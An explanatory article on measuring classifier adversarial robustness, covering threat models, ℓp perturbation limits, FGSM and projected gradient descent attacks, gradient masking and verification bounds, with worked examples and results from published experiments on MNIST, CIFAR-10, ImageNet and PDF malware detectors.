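# Measuring the adversarial robustness of classifiers with projected gradient descent, attack success rate and an epsilon threshold

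## What a robustness test measures

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a photograph "cat" or "lorry", or a file "malicious" or "harmless". An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to classify inputs correctly despite such alterations. Researchers usually measure it by running an attack program with a limit on the size of the alteration and counting how often the attack succeeds.

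Research on adversarial robustness in its present form dates from 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (a 2013 conference paper put online in 2017), approached the subject from computer security. They wanted to know how easily a malicious PDF file could evade a detector, and they developed a method that applied to neural networks as well as to the simpler classifiers covered by earlier work. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the same weakness in deep image classifiers. According to the short history in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), by Brau, Piras and colleagues, including Biggio, the two groups worked independently, and the term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy's group.

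Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give three reasons to test for robustness. The first is security, since spammers and malware authors gain when a filter errs. The second is worst-case reliability. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, whereas a deliberate search for failures may find it quickly. If a determined search finds nothing, random inputs probably won't cause a failure either. The third is comparison with people. Models match human accuracy on many image tasks, yet an attacker can often reduce their accuracy to chance with changes that would not fool even the least informed human. The reason for testing affects how the test should be designed. For example, Carlini and colleagues doubt that many real attackers have a financial motive to make a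 self-driving car misread road signs, so a test of that system makes more sense as a check on worst-case reliability.

### The classifier and its two gradients

A classifier takes a list of numbers, the vector x, and returns one score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image has 28 × 28 grey pixels, so x has 784 entries. Biggio and colleagues divided every grey level by 255, which puts each entry between 0 and 1. The scores also depend on the model's weights, θ, which training adjusts.

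The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how badly the scores fit the correct class y. The usual choice is cross-entropy. If z is the vector of scores, then

$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{\,z_i - z_y}\Big).$$

With two classes, the loss is about 0.31 when the correct class leads by one point and about 1.31 when it trails by one.

Training uses the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights θ, with the inputs held fixed, to shift the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input x, which has one entry per pixel (or per feature). Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel changes, and the attacker uses these rates to shift the input so that the loss rises.

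A linear classifier computes the score w·x + b, where w contains its weights and b is its bias, so the gradient of the score with respect to the input x is w at every x. If the first entry of w is 3, raising the first feature by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03. Biggio and colleagues attacked PDF detectors that counted keywords in a file. Against a linear detector, their attack added the keyword with the most useful weight until its count reached a cap, then moved on to the next. As few as five to ten additions allowed almost every malicious file to evade detection. In a deep network, the input gradient differs from point to point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes it over many small steps, while the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses it only once, at the original input.

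### The size of a change

The perturbation δ is the change that turns x into x + δ. The literature measures the size of δ in four ways, all called ℓp norms, although ℓ0 is strictly a count. The table gives each one for an input with four features, where δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0), and for a change of 0.1 to every pixel of an MNIST digit.

| Norm | What it measures | δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0) | 0.1 on all 784 pixels |
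|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | 0.05 | 2.8 |
| ℓ1 | sum of absolute changes | 0.07 | 78.4 |
| ℓ0 | number of changed features | 2 | 784 |

Epsilon (ε) is the maximum size of the perturbation, and the ε-ball around x is the set of all points within ε of x. Under ℓ∞ this ball is a box, because each pixel can move up or down by as much as ε independently of the others. Under ℓ1 the absolute changes to all the pixels must sum to at most ε, so an attacker who uses the full ε on a few pixels cannot change the rest.

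The attacked input must also stay within the valid input range. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.03, a pixel at 0.99 can fall to 0.96 but rise only to 1. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) defines the permitted region as the part of the ε-ball that lies inside the valid range.

A value of ε can only be interpreted along with its norm and scale. The common image limit of 8/255 in ℓ∞ lets each pixel change by up to eight brightness levels on a 0-to-255 scale, or about 0.031 on a 0-to-1 scale. In their digit experiment, Biggio and colleagues allowed a total change of 5,000 grey levels, which is an ℓ1 limit of about 19.6 on the 0-to-1 scale. The two limits aren't directly comparable, because ℓ1 adds up the changes to all pixels, while ℓ∞ measures only the largest change to any one pixel. Any choice of ε assumes that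 a change this small leaves the input's true class the same.

### The threat model

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses much the same headings in its official taxonomy of attacks. Carlini and colleagues insist on a threat model even when security isn't the motive, because without one, either no experiment could refute a claim of robustness or any experiment could. They add that critics must keep to the threat model too. If a defence is claimed to withstand ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack that needs a larger change may reveal something useful about the system, but it doesn't refute the claim.

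An attacker may want to cause any error (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). An attacker trying to evade a malware detector usually wants only one kind of error, a malicious program classified as harmless.

The main division in attacker knowledge is between white-box and black-box access. In the white-box case, as Jung and Szyller (2026) describe it in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, the attacker has the architecture, parameters, defence mechanism, loss function and gradients. A black-box attacker lacks the model's internals and may have only its answers to a limited number of queries, perhaps with probabilities. Researchers mostly test the white-box case because a classifier that withstands an attacker who knows everything will also withstand one who knows less, but the reverse does not follow. This choice also fits Kerckhoffs'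 principle, an old rule in cryptography that a designer should assume the enemy knows how the system works.

Denying attackers access to a classifier may protect it less than one would hope. Biggio and colleagues ran their PDF attack a second time without access to the target. They trained a substitute detector on 100 files, a fifth as many as the target was trained on, attacked the substitute, and tried the resulting files on the target. The evasion rate was only slightly lower than with full knowledge of the target.

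The last part, capability, includes ε, though a norm limit often describes real attackers poorly. Someone who alters a PDF can easily add objects but can hardly remove any without corrupting the file, so Biggio and colleagues only allowed keyword counts to increase. Carlini and colleagues concede that the ℓp threat model is "highly limited", but argue that a classifier that fails even under this model will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. That argument justifies treating a bad score as a sign of weakness, but it doesn't show that a classifier with a good score is safe in the field.

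### The quantity behind the score

With the threat model fixed, one can write down what the test is after. A common choice is the expected worst-case loss,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

that is, the highest loss anywhere in the permitted region around each input, averaged over inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this expression the basis of both attack and defence: the attacker looks for the maximum over δ, and the trainer looks for weights that make the maximum small.

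Published scores usually count errors instead of averaging losses. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right under every permitted perturbation:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(\varepsilon) = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[f(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for all } \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\big],$$

where f(x) is the predicted class. At ε = 0 this is just clean accuracy. Attacks nevertheless push on the loss, because an error is a yes-or-no matter: it gives the gradient nothing to follow until the prediction has already flipped.

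The main alternative to a fixed limit is to find the smallest perturbation that causes an error for each input. These distances determine robust accuracy at every ε. Suppose a classifier gets one of five test inputs wrong without any perturbation, and the smallest perturbations that cause errors on the other four are 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.20. Clean accuracy is 80%. At ε = 0.03, no allowed perturbation causes an error on two of the five inputs, so robust accuracy is 40%. At ε = 0.1 it is 20%. Averages of the distances are less informative. The mean for the four inputs is 0.07 and the median is 0.035, and the difference comes mostly from the input at 0.20.

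The attack success rate at ε = 0.03 would be 50%, since an attack can make the classifier mislabel two of the four inputs it originally got right. Robust accuracy is calculated over all five inputs, while the success rate usually counts only those four. Both depend on how accurate the classifier was before the attack, so clean accuracy should be reported alongside them. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image classifiers that lists clean accuracy beside accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

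Robust accuracy takes the worst case over perturbations but still averages over inputs. Jung and Szyller object that a figure such as 90% at ε = 4/255 does not show how fragile the most fragile inputs are. They picked training images that seemed to lie near a decision boundary, gave them wrong labels, trained a network on the result, and then searched for a small change to each image that would bring back the right label. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and trained the network on attacked versions of its training images. With 1% of the images relabelled and ε = 8/255, the search succeeded on 91.10% of the images whose wrong label the network had learned. An ordinary attack at the same ε succeeded on 36.82% of ordinary inputs. Images chosen for their position and then mislabelled are not a representative sample, so the 91.10% figure does not correct the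 usual score, but it gives an idea of how much more fragile some inputs can be than the average.

### What an attack can and cannot prove

Nobody can check every point in the ε-ball around a 784-pixel image. An exact answer is possible in principle, but Brau and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete for common neural networks, so the computing time can become impractical as the network grows. Testers therefore run an attack and see whether it finds an adversarial example.

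If the attack finds a perturbation within the limit that changes the classifier's answer to a wrong one, the classifier is not robust on that input, and anyone can verify this by running it on the altered input. If the attack finds no such perturbation, one may still exist that a better attack would find. The test counts the input as robust either way. For a given set of test inputs, measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and the measured attack success rate is a lower bound.

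Tjeng and colleagues measured how loose the bound is for a few small networks. They rewrote each network as a set of linear constraints plus yes-or-no variables and gave it to a solver that could either return an adversarial example or prove that none existed. For some networks, the solver settled every test digit, taking about ten hours for the whole set on modest hardware. The table compares PGD's error count with the exact count for one network design, which its developers trained separately for each ε. Both counts include digits that the network misclassified without any attack.

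| ε (ℓ∞, pixels 0 to 1) | Error without attack | Error found by PGD | Exact error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% |

At ε = 0.1 the PGD figure is nearly right, but at 0.4 it implies a robust accuracy of 60.78% when the true figure is 51.02%. Among the digits classified correctly before the attack, PGD missed roughly 43% of the vulnerable ones. Misses were much more common when the smallest harmful change was close to ε, so that only a small part of the permitted region contained errors. A longer or better-tuned PGD run might have closed some of the gap, but nobody would have known how large the gap was without the exact answer.

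The 2013 PDF experiments show an early case of the same problem. Neural networks at first looked much more robust than the other detectors. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions in the networks' scores, where the gradient is close to zero and the attack stalls after a few steps. When they added a term that pulled the altered file towards known harmless ones, the attack had a direction to follow again, and far more files got past the same networks.

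Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because it is a claim that no attack works, and evidence for it can only come from the failure of serious attempts to break the classifier.

Formal certification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, while an attack gives an upper bound. A certificate proves that no perturbation within ε changes the prediction on a particular input, so this lower bound is the share of inputs that are both correct and certified. The true value can be higher because a verifier that relies on loose approximations will fail to certify some robust inputs (*Cascading Robustness Verification*, 2026). In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) give both bounds for a CIFAR-10 network that they trained with certification in mind. At ε = 8/255, its robust accuracy lies between 35.84%, the certified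 share, and 36.69%, its accuracy under AutoAttack. Another network of the same design, which they trained only against attacks, reached 41.99% under AutoAttack. The verifier could not certify any of the first ten images tested on that network, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each, so the attack's upper bound is the only useful figure available.

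## One gradient step: the fast gradient sign method in 2014

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues searched for harmful perturbations by running a general-purpose optimisation routine on every image they attacked, which can be slow. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced that search with a single gradient computation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It moves each pixel up or down by ε, according to the sign of the loss gradient at that pixel. This is the most damaging change possible within the ε limit for a linear classifier with two classes, but only an approximation of it for a deep network.

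### The best step against a linear score

Take a classifier that computes the score w·x + b and chooses between two classes according to whether the score is positive or negative. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the score. Adding δ to the input changes it by

$$w \cdot \delta = \sum_i w_i \delta_i.$$

Under an ℓ∞ limit, each δᵢ can take any value from −ε to ε whatever the others do, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. Where wᵢ is positive the best choice is +ε, and where it is negative the best choice is −ε. Either way the term adds ε|wᵢ|, so the best perturbation and its effect are

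$$\delta^* = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w), \qquad w \cdot \delta^* = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1.$$

An attacker who wants to lower the score reverses every sign. The best perturbation depends on the norm. Under an ℓ2 limit it is proportional to w, and under an ℓ1 limit the attacker puts the whole perturbation on the feature with the largest weight, much as Biggio's group did with PDF keywords.

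Suppose the input is an MNIST digit with 784 pixels and every weight is either 0.02 or −0.02. Then ‖w‖₁ is 784 × 0.02 = 15.68, and at ε = 0.1 the attack shifts the score by about 1.57, although each pixel contributes only 0.002.

If the score is on the correct side of zero by a margin m, the classifier is robust on that input exactly when m is greater than ε‖w‖₁ (ignoring the limits on pixel values). An input with a margin of 0.5 can be misclassified once ε exceeds about 0.032. One gradient is therefore enough to find the true robust accuracy of a linear two-class model, whereas an attack on a deep network leaves it uncertain.

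### Why random noise is a weak test

If a coin flip instead decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.1, the change in score is a sum of 784 independent terms, each 0.002 or −0.002. Its mean is zero and its standard deviation is √784 × 0.002 = 0.056, so a typical random perturbation moves the score 28 times less than the FGSM perturbation, although both change every pixel by the same amount. For the input with a margin of 0.5, an error would require a shift of almost nine standard deviations in the wrong direction, which has a probability below 10⁻¹⁷. A million noisy copies would almost certainly produce no errors at ε = 0.1, while FGSM causes one at a third of that ε.

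The gap widens with the number of inputs, d. If the weights keep their typical size, the chosen shift grows in proportion to d and the random one in proportion to √d. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 input values, the chosen shift is about 388 times the random one.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a similar result for ℓ2 distances. With high probability, noise in a random direction must be on the order of √d times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation before it changes a linear classifier's prediction. The result extends to non-linear classifiers if the boundary between classes is flat enough. Even if the attacker can only search a random subspace with 1% of the input's dimensions, the smallest adversarial perturbation is only about ten times as long as the unrestricted one.

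Szegedy and colleagues compared random noise with optimised perturbations on a small MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units each. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 per pixel gave an error rate of 5%. Perturbations optimised against the same network gave an error rate of 100%, with a root-mean-square change of only 0.058 per pixel.

### From a linear score to a network

A deep network has no single weight vector, but close to x its loss behaves roughly like a linear function:

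$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y).$$

The input gradient takes the place of w, and the same argument gives the FGSM formula:

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The attacker runs the network on x, computes the loss for the correct label, and backpropagates to get the gradient of the loss at each pixel. The attacker then adds ε to each pixel with a positive gradient and subtracts ε from each pixel with a negative one. Because only the sign is used, a pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient. If the linear approximation held over the whole step, the loss would rise by ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient.

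The result may contain impossible pixel values, so *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) clips every pixel to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping has a large effect on MNIST, where most pixels are close to pure black or pure white and so have room to move in only one direction. If the signs of the weights in the worked example were unrelated to the pixel values, clipping would cut the shift from 1.57 to about 0.78.

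For a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong class and lowers the loss for that class. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, write the step as

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{\mathrm{target}})\big).$$

They often used the class that the network rated least likely, so the attack didn't need the true label. They tried this on Inception v3, an image network trained in the ordinary way on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A step of 8 grey levels out of 255 cut its accuracy from 78.4% to 27.2%, counting any wrong answer as an error.

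### The 2014 experiments

Goodfellow and colleagues tried FGSM on several kinds of classifier. Logistic regression and softmax regression are linear models, the first for two classes and the second for several. A maxout network is a neural network in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. A radial basis function (RBF) network is far from linear, because each of its units responds only to inputs near a particular point.

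| Model | Data | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Maxout network after FGSM training | MNIST | 0.25 | 17.9% | 81.4% |
| Twelve maxout networks combined | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | not given |
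| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Without an attack, the logistic regression model got 1.6% of its 3s and 7s wrong. FGSM finds the worst-case perturbation for this model, so the rise to 99% error under attack shows that almost every digit had a margin smaller than 0.25 × ‖w‖₁.

These historical results can't be fairly ranked against current robustness scores. The MNIST limit of 0.25 is about eight times the common image limit of 8/255, which Goodfellow and colleagues justified on the grounds that people can still read the altered digits. They rescaled the CIFAR-10 pixels to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the 0.1 in the table isn't a tenth of the original brightness range. The error rates for the deep networks are also only lower bounds.

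The paper's GoogLeNet example uses a single photograph. FGSM changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a deep network trained on ImageNet, with ε = 0.007, which on that network's input scale is one grey level of an 8-bit image. One photograph is not enough to measure an error rate, but Kurakin and colleagues later reported FGSM error rates of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet for ε between 2 and 32 grey levels.

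The 17.9% in the table comes from an early form of adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on the average of two losses, one for the clean digit and one for its FGSM version, and recomputed the attack as the weights changed. Error under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Error on clean digits also fell, from 0.94% for an earlier maxout network to an average of 0.78% over five runs of a larger one.

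They also trained networks on random noise of the same maximum size, to see whether the gradient's direction mattered. A network trained with a random +ε or −ε on each pixel still had an error rate of 86.2% under FGSM, and one trained on noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε had 90.4%. Random noise probably didn't help much because, as in the coin-flip calculation, it rarely moves the score far, so it rarely gives the network a difficult example to learn from.

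### The linear explanation and its critics

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Designers favour components that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train, and in a nearly linear function of many inputs, tiny changes to each input can add up to a large change in the output. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier suggested that adversarial examples lie in rare "pockets" of the input space, and many researchers had blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks.

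This would explain why a single step along the gradient works so often, and why simple linear models fail as well. It would also explain why an adversarial example made for one model often fools another, if both have learned roughly the same linear function. Goodfellow and colleagues tested that idea with examples made for a maxout network. When a softmax model also misclassified one of these examples, it gave the same wrong answer as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. For an RBF network, which is much less linear, the figure was 54.3%.

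*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) later gave some theoretical support for one-step attacks. It studied networks with random weights and inputs with d entries and length √d. With high probability, the output and the length of its gradient are both around 1, and the gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than √d. A step of length around 1 along the gradient is therefore enough to flip the sign of the output. For an input with 784 entries, that step is roughly 1/28 of the input's length. The theorem covers only untrained networks, and training can change the shape of the function considerably.

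Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object to the argument from dimension. Adding pixels increases the perturbation's effect, but it also increases the score w·x that the perturbation has to overcome, so their ratio need not change. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Making the classifier misclassify 99% of the digits took a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes.

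They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the noise, and the only way to push an image across its boundary was to turn the right half grey, which a person would also notice.

Both points count against the claim that linearity and high dimension alone are enough to make a classifier fragile, but they don't affect the comparison with random noise. With equal-sized weights, a chosen perturbation of a 200 × 200 image still moves the score 200 times as far as one with random signs typically would.

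A more direct challenge is that networks may not be close to linear along the FGSM step. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the input space into regions and apply a different linear function in each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gave a method for finding every region that a straight line passes through. The line from an image to its FGSM version crossed many regions, usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction. In one comparison of ordinarily trained networks, the median ratio of the first count to the second was 1.36.

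The linear approximation could still be good if neighbouring regions had nearly the same slope. Sotoudeh and Thakur checked this by comparing the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line, and found an average error of more than 250%. They conclude that the linear explanation's basic assumption is false. That is fair if the assumption is taken literally, but FGSM can succeed without it. The attack uses only the signs of the gradient, and it works whenever the classifier gets the image at the end of the step wrong, even if the gradient changes along the way. The curvature does undermine the idea that the end of the step is the worst point within ε.

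### What a one-step test can miss

Even for ordinary networks, the gradient at the original image is evidently not the best one to use. Tramèr and colleagues moved each pixel by ε/2 in a random direction, then took an FGSM-style step of ε/2 from there. The total change stayed within the same ε, and the attack still computed only one gradient. With the least-likely class as the target and ε = 16/256, splitting the step this way raised the error rate of an ordinary Inception v3 network from 69.6% to 80.0%.

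Accuracy figures at different values of ε can expose the same weakness. True robust accuracy cannot rise as ε grows, because every perturbation allowed at a small ε is also allowed at a larger one. But when Kurakin and colleagues ran the one-step targeted attack on ordinary Inception v3, accuracy was 27.2% at an ε of 8 grey levels and 29.5% at 16. The 29.5% must be too high, because the attack missed errors that smaller changes could cause.

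Training a network against a one-step attack makes that attack a much less reliable test of robustness. Tramèr and colleagues explain that training can reduce the loss on FGSM examples either by making the network robust or by bending its loss surface near the training data so that the gradient no longer points towards harmful changes. Researchers call the second effect gradient masking. In an Inception v3 network that Kurakin's group had trained on one-step examples, the plain one-step attack gave an error rate of 26.6%. Taking the random half-step first raised it to 64.8%, compared with 58.3% for an attack with two gradient steps.

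Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on one-step adversarial examples and then tested it against attacks at 16 grey levels. Its accuracy was 73.9% under the one-step attack and 1.5% under an attack that repeated small steps.

Kurakin and colleagues also found that some networks trained on FGSM examples classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones. FGSM uses the true label to compute its step, and the step is so predictable that a network can learn to infer the label from the pattern of changes. They call this label leaking and advise against using FGSM with the true label to evaluate robustness. One remedy is to use the network's predicted label instead.

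Researchers still train on one-step attacks because they take little compute, but networks trained this way can suddenly lose their robustness to multi-step attacks. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples at ε = 8/255. Within one pass through the training data, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%, while the network stayed robust to FGSM. In a second run with more frequent measurements, the cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions (1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular) fell from 0.82 to 0.00 within 100 training batches.

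*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) plotted FGSM accuracy against ε for a network that had failed in this way. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was high again at 6/255. A test at 6/255 alone would have made the network look robust, although changes a third of that size fooled it.

The maxout network of 2014 shows a mild version of the same thing. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined it and found label leaking on 79 of the 10,000 test digits at ε = 0.3, which is few compared with the errors that FGSM caused. In the original experiments, the FGSM-trained network had an error rate of 17.9% on FGSM examples computed on the network itself, but 19.6% on examples computed on an ordinary maxout network. An attacker with full access could have used the second set too, so the network's true error rate at ε = 0.25 was at least 19.6%.

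## Many steps with projection: PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10

FGSM goes to the edge of the permitted region in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many shorter steps and computes a new gradient for each one. If a step leaves the permitted region, the attack moves the input back to the nearest permitted point. Kurakin and colleagues used an early version, the basic iterative method, which starts at the original image and changes each pixel by one grey level per step. Mądry and colleagues started from random points and used PGD both to train networks and to test them.

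### The algorithm

To attack an input x with correct label y, the tester chooses a limit ε, a step size α, a maximum number of steps and a number of restarts. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attack runs as follows.

1. Pick a random starting perturbation δ, with each entry between −ε and ε.
2. Run the classifier on x + δ and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at that point.
3. Add α to each entry of δ that has a positive gradient, and subtract α from each entry that has a negative one.
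4. If δ is now outside the ε-ball, project it back.
5. Clip x + δ to the valid input range.
6. Check the prediction. If it is wrong, save the altered input and stop. Otherwise go back to line 2, until the steps run out.
7. If the run found no error, start again from a new random point. Count the input as robust only if every run fails.

Lines 2 to 5 make up a single update,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

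where Π stands for the projection and the clipping. The attack climbs the loss, so "ascent" would be the more accurate name. The "descent" refers to the negative of the loss.

Projection replaces δ with the closest perturbation that respects the limit. Under ℓ∞ this means clipping each entry separately, and under ℓ2 it means shrinking the whole vector:

$$\Pi_\infty(\delta)_i = \min\big(\max(\delta_i, -\varepsilon),\, \varepsilon\big), \qquad \Pi_2(\delta) = \delta \cdot \min\Big(1,\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert \delta \rVert_2}\Big).$$

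If δ = (0.3, 0.4) and ε = 0.25, the ℓ∞ projection is (0.25, 0.25). The ℓ2 length of δ is 0.5, twice the limit, so the ℓ2 projection halves both entries and gives (0.15, 0.2). Only the ℓ∞ projection can change the direction of δ. For ℓ2 attacks, Mądry and colleagues also changed line 3 to use the gradient, rescaled to a fixed length, instead of its sign.

Clipping to the valid range can't push the input past the ε limit. The original input is valid, so clipping an entry only brings it closer to its original value.

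### A worked example

Suppose an input has two features, and near this input the loss depends on the perturbation as

$$L(\delta) = 4\delta_2 - 100(\delta_1 - 0.05)^2.$$

The classifier makes an error when the loss exceeds 0.5, and the perturbation is limited to ε = 0.2 in ℓ∞. Raising δ₂ always increases the loss, but raising δ₁ increases it only up to δ₁ = 0.05, after which the loss falls steeply. The gradient of the loss is (−200(δ₁ − 0.05), 4), which equals (10, 4) at the starting point (0, 0).

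Both entries of the gradient are positive, so FGSM moves both features up by the full 0.2. At (0.2, 0.2) the loss is 0.8 − 2.25 = −1.45, down from −0.25 at the start. FGSM fails, so a test that used only FGSM would count this input as robust.

The table follows PGD with α = 0.05, starting from zero instead of a random point to keep the numbers simple.

| Step | δ₁ | δ₂ | Loss | Signs of the gradient at this point |
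|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | +, + |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0, + |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0, + |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0, + |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0, + |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 (0.25 before projection) | 0.80 | 0, + |

After one step, the gradient for δ₁ is zero and PGD stops changing it. The loss passes 0.5 at step 3, where an attack with early stopping would end. If the run continues, the perturbation reaches the edge of the permitted region at step 4, and projection keeps it there from step 5 on. In this example, the final loss of 0.80 is also the highest in the region.

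Other step sizes do worse. With α = 0.01 and ten steps, PGD only reaches (0.05, 0.10), where the loss is 0.40, and finds no error. With α = 0.2, it jumps back and forth between (0.2, 0.2), where the loss is −1.45, and (0, 0.2), where the loss is 0.55. The second point is an error, so the attack succeeds on every even-numbered step. A tester who checked only the last point of a run with an odd number of steps would miss this error. The program should check every point in the run, or at least keep the best one.

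### Choosing the settings

The number of steps multiplied by α limits how far the attack can move a pixel. A pixel may have to cross the whole permitted interval, which is 2ε wide. When Mądry and colleagues tested networks at several values of ε, they used 100 steps of size 2.5ε/100 so that PGD could reach the boundary from any starting point and still move further.

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tested ten-step PGD on classifiers of cybersecurity data with five step sizes between 0.005 and 0.10. PGD was weaker than FGSM at a step size of 0.01 and stronger only at 0.05 and above. The paper attributes this to the scaling of tabular data, but small steps would limit PGD on images in the same way. Ten steps of 0.01 can change a feature by at most 0.1, so when ε is larger than that, PGD starting from the original input cannot reach the boundary that FGSM reaches in one step.

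A fixed step size also limits PGD to a discrete set of points, and it may start to cycle through them. PGD is deterministic after its random start, so once it returns to an earlier point it will repeat the same steps forever, and the tester can stop it. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) used early stopping to cut the number of steps on several ImageNet networks, often by a factor of ten. Undefended networks need few steps anyway, with a median of three for a ResNet-50 at ε = 4/255 and α = ε/4. Most of the computing time goes on images where the attack fails, because it uses every step on them.

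*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) found that under fixed-step PGD the loss tends to level off after a few steps, often below the highest value another attack can reach. A high step count is therefore weak evidence that a test was thorough. The paper's variant, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of 2ε. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than 75% of the recent moves raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then resumes from the best point so far. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD gave a lower robust accuracy on 32 of 43 networks than the best of six versions of ordinary PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum). *AttackBench* (2024), which compared 102 implementations of gradient attacks, found that Auto-PGD combined with a search over ε is also workable for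 finding small perturbations, even compared with attacks designed for that purpose.

The choice of loss matters as well. When a network is extremely confident in the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD stays where it is. The usual alternative is the margin loss,

$$\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y,$$

which is positive exactly when some wrong class outscores the correct one. Its gradient doesn't shrink as the network's confidence grows.

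PGD with the margin loss can still miss an adversarial input that exists. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a single number as input and three classes. One wrong class overtakes the correct class at the left end of the permitted interval, while the other comes close at the right end but never overtakes it. The margin loss rises towards both ends, so a run that starts in the right half climbs to the right and fails. With two random starts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5² = 75%.

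Gowal and colleagues' attack, MultiTargeted, runs separately for each wrong class t and maximises z_t − z_y, so it always succeeds in this example. They prove that for a linear classifier it finds the best perturbation with one run per wrong class. In their simulation of a million random three-class linear classifiers, ordinary PGD with two restarts found an error in 96.16% of the cases where one existed. There is no such proof for deep networks, and they could construct cases where ordinary PGD does better.

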